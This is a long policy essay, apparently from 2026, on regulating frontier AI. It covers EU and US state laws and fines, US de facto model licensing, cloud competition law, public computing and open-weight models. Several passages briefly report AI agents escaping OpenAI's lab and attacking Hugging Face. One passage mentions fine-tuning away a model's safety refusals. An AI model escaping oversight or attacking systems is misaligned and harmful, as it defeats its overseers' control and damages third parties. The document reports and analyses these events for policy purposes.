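The Commission may be unable to punish either company, because both incidents happened during testing. The provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but it uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody had planned for OpenAI's agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Stanciuc's account mentions that the incidents could count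 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the exemption covers them, the Act does little to constrain unreleased models, which include the most powerful ones. A developer could use such a model for a year to speed up its own research, and the heaviest duties might begin only when it put the model on sale.

A fine would probably take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with that law, from entering the country. The AI Office can expect similar pressure if it fines an American developer.

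Uuk also describes an open letter that urges EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories say the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, but a team of 36 cannot do much checking.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

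A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The voluntary frameworks previously carried no legal penalty. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or neighbour who notices a breach has to persuade that office to act.

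SB 53 covers more of what developers do internally than the AI Act does. The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California has authority before a model goes on sale, when the EU may have none, but it can fine a developer very little, and the EU's penalty is far larger.

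The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap in California's SB 53. Developers must report a loss of control that injures someone or does major property damage, but an intrusion can be serious without doing either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that this was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

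OpenAI may have broken the law in another way. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint would have meant little a year earlier, when no statute obliged OpenAI to follow its framework.

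California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights public nuisance, a much older legal idea under which someone who endangers the public can be made to stop and repair the damage.

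Nuisance law can cost developers more than SB 53. In 2019, three companies paid $305 million to settle a lead paint case brought by California cities and counties. But the case took 19 years, and no court has decided whether an escaped AI agent is a public nuisance.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

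Congress could override both states through pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state ones. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, however, and Congress has not passed a law that pre-empts them.

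### What the fines amount to

The official text of the European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. (Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 per cent for refusing documents or access, but the text lists those refusals under the 3 per cent cap.) For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the most the Commission could demand is

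0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The other penalties differ greatly from that figure. Mills describes the bill in the last row, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Cost to a developer with $50 billion in revenue | Time to earn it back in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
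| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million if one violation lasts a year | 16 hours |

If skipping a test would earn a developer $200 million, the EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of receiving that fine were above 13 per cent. California's maximum fine would not be enough even if punishment were certain, unless the state could prove more than 200 separate violations.

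The EU's cap also lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. If revenue has quadrupled in a year, from $12.5 billion to $50 billion, 3 per cent of the earlier figure is $375 million, less than three days of current revenue. Alphabet's cap, which Christoph puts at over €9 billion, is much higher because it depends on the whole company's turnover, including search advertising.

The calculation leaves out the Commission's power to close the EU market to the developer. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost $10 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits like Bonta's and customers who would leave after an official finding. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine.

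### Washington's voluntary framework

The US federal government has no comparable statute. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could share information about software flaws.

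The order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that it could not have required licences, because it cites no statute that would allow the government to do so, and courts would quickly block a requirement imposed without one.

Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in the United States, and a company with millions of online customers cannot easily check everyone's nationality. This is probably why Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Both became available again on 1 July.

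At first, it was unclear whether the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in court over its exclusion from the Pentagon. A comment published with Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected retaliation. But on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's case that Anthropic was not being singled out. A grudge against Anthropic cannot explain the limits on OpenAI's release, though it may have affected how harshly the government treated Anthropic.

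Observers with very different politics reached Lee's conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof of its prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the system would be involuntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but then declined to publish it. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also concluded that a licensing system existed in practice.

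"Licensing" fairly describes the effect, since a developer had to satisfy officials before selling a model. But applicants for an ordinary licence can read the conditions beforehand, and a court can review the decision.

### Reasons, replies and appeals

Before the European Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with limits to protect other companies' secrets. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The 21-day minimum for a reply is longer than the time Anthropic's models were off the American market.

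This would be too slow if someone were using a model to attack a power grid, so the Commission also has an emergency power. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the evidence suggests on its face that the developer broke the Act. The developer does not get its 21 days, but the Commission must still identify a public rule that the developer appears to have broken.

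Anthropic had no such rule to consult. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, and Transformer called it arbitrary and after the fact. Transformer also noted that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The objection is to how officials decided, so it would stand even if Fable 5 was dangerous.

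An appeal would have been difficult. Companies can appeal an export decision within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most actions under the 2018 export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim. There is a partial precedent from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that this was an unlawful restraint on speech, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule. No court has settled whether a model's weights count as speech.

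OpenAI was in some ways in a weaker position than Anthropic because it had accepted a request, so there was no order for a judge to overturn. A voluntary system can therefore leave a company with fewer rights than a compulsory one if refusing would bring the treatment Anthropic received.

### Bills before Congress

The Schatz–Warner bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would have to work under a statute, which is an improvement on unpublished arrangements with individual companies. But the same department took Anthropic's models off the market, so much would depend on whether a president could replace board members who disagreed.

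Anthropic had been circulating a different bill privately, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than legislation already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

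The court-order requirement would have protected Anthropic in June, but it would also protect a developer with something to hide. Evidence of an imminent catastrophe is usually inside the company, and a government without a right of inspection might never get enough of it to persuade a judge. Unlicensed evaluators would make this worse if developers could choose lenient ones. Overriding state laws would do more harm than good if it removed SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework without a comparable replacement.

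Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, since it would be writing rules for itself and its competitors, but that doesn't make a court order a bad idea. A bill could combine a court order with compulsory inspection and licensed evaluators, so that the government would need a judge's approval to block a model but not to inspect it.

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in the new Congress.

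### Regulating models, developers or uses

These bills reflect an older disagreement about what the law should regulate. Three hypothetical cases illustrate it: a large developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, a small start-up fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model for hacking, and a police force uses an ordinary chatbot to profile protesters.

A law covering models trained with more than a set amount of compute applies to the large developer's model even if nobody outside the company uses it, provided the law takes effect before release. It may miss the start-up, whose fine-tuning takes little compute, and it does not constrain the police. The threshold also becomes less reliable as developers get more capability from the same compute.

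In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as companies. The law would cover a developer that, for example, spent more than a certain amount on AI research. Regulators could then examine its security, its internal use of models and its treatment of staff who raise concerns, none of which is a property of a particular model. This approach suits the problem of concentrated power better than the alternatives, because a secret loyalty or a plot by executives would begin inside the company. It would still miss a start-up below the threshold, and a foreign developer might ignore it.

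Only a rule about uses would restrain the police force. Many in the industry prefer such rules because they also spare harmless applications. But they can come too late to prevent harm. A ban on using AI to attack a hospital does little good if the attackers are abroad and already have the model.

Existing laws combine rules on models, companies and uses. SB 53 applies to models above a compute threshold and puts its main duties on companies above a revenue threshold, while the AI Act has duties for general-purpose models and rules on uses such as hiring and policing. This combination makes sense because start-ups, developers and police need different rules, but legislators tend to leave out one kind of user.

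### The exemption for armies and spies

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. If a system also has civilian uses, its provider must comply with the Act, but an army can still use it for military purposes without being subject to the Act.

Frontier developers keep their ordinary duties even when an army is their customer. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU could make Anthropic test Claude's ability to attack computer networks, but it could not use the Act to stop a member state's armed forces from choosing targets with Claude.

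The exemption's boundary is also unclear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) notes that in 2020 the Court of Justice limited a similar exception to purely governmental activity. The Act's version also covers private companies and may conflict with that ruling. Governments might also invoke national security for ordinary policing or border control, since EU law defines national and public security in similar terms. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a comparable exemption.

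European data protection law fills part of the gap. If an intelligence agency obtains personal data from a private company, data protection rules and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can still apply. All EU members also remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The remaining gap is widest for autonomous weapons, where there may be no personal data and the people at risk live elsewhere.

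The exemption has legitimate reasons behind it. Member states never gave the EU responsibility for their national security, and publishing the details of a weapon could help an enemy. These reasons support separate oversight, with secret hearings and inspectors with security clearance, but they don't justify having no binding rules, which leaves the most dangerous customers with the fewest limits.

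### When the regulator wants the product

A government that decides whether a developer can sell a model may also want to use that model for war or surveillance. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May that vetting models before release would let the executive branch extract concessions from developers, because they would need officials' approval to earn revenue from their models. It compared this to China, where the government decides which AI products people can use and what content those products can produce.

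Officials have a lot of leverage even if they never refuse a model outright. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's yearly revenue from $50 billion to $62.5 billion. A 30-day delay would cost the developer about $1 billion, two-thirds of the EU's maximum fine, without any finding of wrongdoing. If an official hinted that a looser military contract would speed up the decision, the company would have a strong reason to sign it.

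Inspectors can also abuse their access. The Commission has the right to have a developer's logs switched off, which keeps the company from learning what the inspectors are looking for. But without those logs, it is harder for anyone else to discover whether an inspector copied the weights for an intelligence service. An independent body could keep such a record without showing it to the developer.

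It is better to limit how governments use these powers than to take them away, which would leave developers to restrain themselves. There are precedents for such limits even where security is at stake. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property. The government kept its classified evidence secret, and the two sides later settled.

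A similar rule for AI would have to work quickly. Congress could let the government order a dangerous model withdrawn at once, but have the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. Federal courts already use that limit for temporary restraining orders issued without hearing the other side. Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal would then have needed a judge's approval. The judge might well have deferred to the government on national security, but officials would at least have had to put their reasons in writing.

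Published criteria would help a developer tell, before a case reached court, whether officials were treating it like its competitors. The government could publish which capabilities trigger a review, how long a review may last and who decides, while keeping the details of its tests secret so that developers could not train a model merely to pass them. Criteria for AI go out of date quickly, so the government would have to revise them often, but developers could challenge an outdated public rule more easily than a secret one.

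Neither courts nor published criteria would expose a deal that suits both the government and the developer. A developer that gets fast approval and a large contract in return for building surveillance tools has no reason to sue. Legislators are better placed to discover such a deal, if the law gives a bipartisan committee the full framework, every request officials make under it and every concession a developer offers in return. A majority loyal to the president may not want to look, so the minority members would need the same access. Congress would first have to obtain the framework, which the administration was still refusing to discuss in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

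## Competition law, public computing and open models

A government and a developer can strike a private bargain more easily when there are few developers. A legislature can try to give the developer more rivals and its customers more alternatives, instead of policing the bargain. Competition authorities, public computing centres and publishers of open-weight models have all tried to spread economic power, with very different results.

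### Partnerships that fall short of mergers

Competition law mainly lets an authority block mergers that would substantially reduce competition and punish dominant companies for abusing their position. It does not forbid a company from being large or winning its market with a better product.

Merger control has done little in frontier AI because the cloud companies bought stakes in the leading developers instead of buying them outright. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it had no merger to review, since Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Seven EU member states asked the European Commission to examine the same deal, but withdrew the request after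 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals of mergers that national authorities had no power to review themselves.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) compares what the cloud companies invested with what the developers promised to spend on those companies' services.

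| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the investors' money therefore returns to them as cloud revenue. Anthropic promised to pay Google more than Google had invested. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. At least one contract effectively kept the developer from launching a new model on its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud. The cloud companies also gained access to their partners' models, methods and finances, which could help them build competing products.

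This is the best public evidence on the contracts, but it covers only the period up to September 2024, and the FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In the FTC's announcement, then-chair Lina Khan warned that such partnerships can lock companies in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. She left the post days later, when the administration changed. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 had a different subject, potential harm to consumers.

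Commercial pressure loosened the closest of these ties more than any authority did. OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was providing, so in January 2025 the two companies ended Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's work. That November, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

### Rules for the cloud

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms before anyone has proved an abuse. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission applied it to cloud services for the first time, naming Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Neither service met the law's usual test, which includes 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mostly to organisations, so their individual users are hard to count.

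The Commission acted anyway because the two services are the largest in the EU and customers find them hard to leave. It also thinks heavy investment in AI is strengthening their position (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). Within six months, both companies must let customers move data out continuously and switch between the software services offered through the cloud.

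The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. For Amazon, whose revenue was $638 billion in 2024, that would be nearly $64 billion. The Commission's first two fines under this law were much smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

Easier switching should reduce a provider's leverage over its customers, but the new duties don't stop a cloud company from owning or favouring a developer. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other rules fit cloud services, and the Commission is still studying how well the law can regulate them. When the Commission announced its provisional view in June, Amazon objected that another EU law, the Data Act, already covered the cloud, and Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini (both quoted by Euronext). Microsoft's complaint is self-interested but has some merit. Google designs its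 own chips, runs the third-largest cloud and trains a frontier model, yet the decision leaves its cloud out.

In Britain, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider giving the same two companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. Tech Policy Press reports that in March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments on exit fees and on making services work together. The CMA opened a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes expects the choice to raise doubts about whether the CMA is using its new powers enough.

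A much stronger remedy would bar cloud companies from the model business. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) takes the idea from the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in. As a result, a railway had no coal of its own to favour over a competitor's. Such a rule is also easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, not whether it treated every customer fairly.

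Under this rule, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. If the rule also covered investments, it would cut developers off from some of their richest backers. In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, as part of the remedy for its search monopoly. Anthropic objected that this would hurt its ability to compete, and the department dropped the request in March 2025. Separation could leave fewer frontier developers, at least until developers can raise enough money elsewhere, as Anthropic hopes to do on the stock market.

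### Suppliers beyond the reach of competition law

Concentration is greatest among the companies that supply the cloud providers. Competition law has worked there when authorities acted before a monopoly formed. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. Acting against ASML is much harder. It became the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines mainly by developing ones that worked. An authority could fine ASML for abusing that position, but it could not create a competitor.

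Governments control several of these chokepoints, and a competition authority cannot fine a foreign government. The Dutch government decides which of ASML's machines can go to China, and the Chinese government decides who can buy its gallium.

Even punishing a company that obeys such a government is difficult. In 2013 American buyers of vitamin C won a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese producers that had fixed prices. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021 because Chinese law had required the price-fixing. If Beijing told its gallium producers to cut off American chipmakers, they would have a similar defence.

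Governments can use competition law to apply pressure in a trade dispute. In September 2025, during trade talks between the United States and China, China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law.

### A duty to serve everyone

Railways and telephone companies have long had to serve every customer on equal terms, with limited exceptions. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chipmakers, cloud companies and developers should have similar duties and publish their prices. A hospital could then insist on buying access to a model that another hospital already had.

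However, a developer with a model like Claude Mythos Preview would then have to sell it to people who planned to exploit the software flaws it found. American railways face a similar problem with chlorine, a poisonous gas they must carry even though a ruptured tank car can kill people nearby. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the federal regulator to excuse it from quoting prices for some long chlorine shipments, and the regulator refused. Federal safety rules for tank cars protect the public whichever railway carries the gas.

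An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer refuse customers only for reasons it had published and applied to everyone, such as poor security or an unverified identity. A rejected customer, such as a hospital that Anthropic turned down, could appeal to a regulator. The comparison fails when a customer hides its intentions. A stronger tank car makes chlorine safer regardless of who ordered it, but a criminal with a respectable front company could pass the checks and use the model's full abilities. The developer would still have to monitor how customers used the model and be free to cut one off immediately, leaving any dispute until afterwards.

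A duty to serve could also remove a check on governments. If the law had required developers to accept every lawful use, Anthropic's refusal would have been illegal, and the Pentagon would not have needed to threaten the company. Legislators could avoid this by permitting any restriction that a developer applies to all its customers. Anthropic could then have kept its ban on mass surveillance, though it might have had to withdraw the looser terms it gave national security agencies.

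Interoperability rules raise fewer problems. Narechania and Sitaraman compare them to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change networks. If developers used a common interface, a program written for OpenAI's model could send its requests to Google's instead. Customers could switch developers more easily, and a developer could still refuse a dangerous customer.

### Public computing and public models

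A public option is a service that a government offers alongside private ones. In AI it usually means a supercomputer for researchers and small companies. Several governments have built or planned one, but cloud companies spend far more. Microsoft's capital spending, nearly all of it on cloud and AI, was $19 billion in the quarter ending June 2024.

| Programme | Size | Time Microsoft took to spend as much in mid-2024 |
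|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer | £225 million | 1.5 days |
| National AI Research Resource, as proposed to the US government in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 12 days |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories", announced in 2025 | €20 billion | More than three months |

The gap has grown since. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the quarter ending September 2025.

The American programme began as a pilot in January 2024. Nvidia contributed $30 million worth of support and Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits. Narechania and Sitaraman had this kind of arrangement in mind when they warned that a public programme could entrench the big cloud companies if it simply bought computing from them. They prefer a government-run cluster or a cooperative cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and government.

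Switzerland has gone further and trained a public model. Two of its universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six calculations per parameter per token:

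6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is below the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Amodei predicted in 2024 that a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion to train in 2025 or 2026, two to four times the six-year budget proposed for the American programme.

Public computing on this scale could run a backup model for hospitals or let a university repeat a developer's safety tests, but it won't produce a rival to Claude or GPT. A much bigger public cluster would bring back the worry about government control. Officials could deny computing time to their critics unless an independent body allocated it, as panels of astronomers do with time on public telescopes.

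### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models have given customers more alternatives than public programmes have. A ministry that downloads one can run it on its own machines or on capacity rented from almost any cloud provider, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Even a ministry that prefers Claude can keep an open-weight model as a backup, which limits what Anthropic can charge.

Narechania and Sitaraman nevertheless call open source an imperfect substitute for competition. Users still need chips and usually cloud computing. A dominant company can also publish software to strengthen its own position. Meta released PyTorch, the leading tool academic researchers use to build models, and can easily adopt what they make with it. Google's Android is open source, yet it and Apple's iOS remain the only viable mobile operating systems.

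The supply of open models also depends on companies that can change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a manifesto for open-source AI in July 2024. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Without new releases, customers could keep the models they have but would gradually fall behind.

Public funding, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, could make the supply more reliable. They also hope that blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, can help people train AI together across a network. Their editorial offers no evidence that such a network could train a frontier model, and they acknowledge that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation. The network would still need chips that somebody owns, even if a shared record can show who contributed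 computing power.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, which protects honest users and criminals alike. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June, but Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could not withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November. Moonshot also cannot see how people use their copies, ban abusers or make anyone install a fix. Users can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

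### Removing the dangerous parts

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before release by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model scored 33 per cent, so the removal reduced the improvement by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

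The likely reason is that a model good at reading and writing code is also good at finding flaws in it, whether or not its training covered attacks. Filtering seems to work better for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, though they could use it when a prompt supplied it. A developer may therefore be able to publish a model with little knowledge of how to weaponise a virus, but probably not one that is excellent at programming and bad at hacking.

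Criminals were already using AI more that autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) states that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate, and many of the breaches probably involved AI.

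These figures count against open-weight models, but they don't show that openness caused the rise. The British agency said attackers were using both cheap open models and illegally resold access to models, so keeping a model closed did not always keep it from criminals. The rise also began before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

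### The dilemma of dispersal and control

The choice between spreading powerful AI and restricting it rests on five premises:

1. The most capable models give their holders power over people who lack them.
2. The fewer holders there are, the more easily one of them can dominate everyone else.
3. The same models can help someone cause mass harm.
4. The more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will cause such harm.
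5. Nobody can remove the harmful abilities, or defend against them, well enough to make wide access safe.

If all five are true, spreading the models reduces the danger of domination but increases the danger of misuse, and restricting them does the reverse.

The fourth premise is partly arithmetic. If each of n holders independently has a probability q of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

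1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 0.5 per cent with five holders and 63 per cent with a thousand. Publishing the weights makes everyone with enough hardware a holder.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which scientists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. A few people would have used it even if everyone else objected, and civilisation might not have survived. AI could lead to a similar discovery in biology. Bostrom accepts that preventing such a disaster might require governments to monitor everybody all the time, which would be an extraordinary power to give them.

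Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued the opposite in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He said licensing would give a few companies and governments full use of the best models while everyone else got a limited version, and that this imbalance of power could be more dangerous than misuse. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much an open model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine or a closed model, and found that most studies of misuse had not answered the question.

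The autumn attacks fit this last argument fairly well, since the methods were familiar and known defences worked. They are much weaker evidence about future models that might help someone make a pathogen, because no software update would protect people from it. A developer cannot take back a model once it is published, so uncertainty about such abilities is a reason to delay publication. Someone other than the developer should decide how long to wait, because a company that sells access to a closed model profits from the delay.

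Howard's side also has a problem with the second premise. Open-weight models lag behind the best ones, so publishing them doesn't give anyone the means to resist a company with a much better model and far more compute. It does let customers avoid depending on frontier developers, and it gives criminals a tool. Publication therefore helps a lot to prevent exclusion, but much less to prevent the coups described earlier.

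### Between the two

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of publishing some models may outweigh the benefits, and that developers can often get many of the benefits in other ways. One is staged release, in which they give a small group access first and widen it as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months, and Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview.

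Staged access helps only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If that happens six months later, the first group given access has only those six months to repair its software.

Another compromise is to limit the best models to several competing holders. Suppose each rival independently has a 50 per cent chance of detecting and stopping another holder's attempt to seize power. Increasing the number of rivals from one to four would cut the attempt's chance of success from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). With four rivals, the chance of catastrophic misuse in the earlier example is only 0.5 per cent a year. A handful of holders would then provide most of the protection against domination that dispersal offers, with a small part of the misuse risk.

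Real holders are less independent than this. The three leading American developers answer to the same government, which could order all of them to help it, and some share investors or depend on the same chips. They also race one another, which makes each less willing to delay a dangerous model. Adding a holder in another country would make the group more independent but might worsen the race.

Shared ownership would also divide power within a holder. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on the separation of powers and federalism to propose checks among citizens, states, companies and AI systems, though it assumes a liberal democracy that can distribute power. Narechania and Sitaraman's cooperatives are more concrete, since users would own the system and vote on how to run it. Universities, hospitals and governments could jointly own a frontier model and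 require two-thirds of members to approve any military use.

Such a group would have to raise billions of dollars and agree on a policy while its competitors trained their next models. A joint project between one government and its companies could move faster, but its voting members would be subject to the government their votes were supposed to restrain. Even an international cooperative would have to keep its chips in some country, and that country could seize them by force.

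## Treaties and control of computing hardware

Chips are always in some country, so a government can find them, count them and refuse to supply more. Nobody can do that with an algorithm or a copied model, which is why people who want an enforceable limit on frontier AI usually start with hardware.

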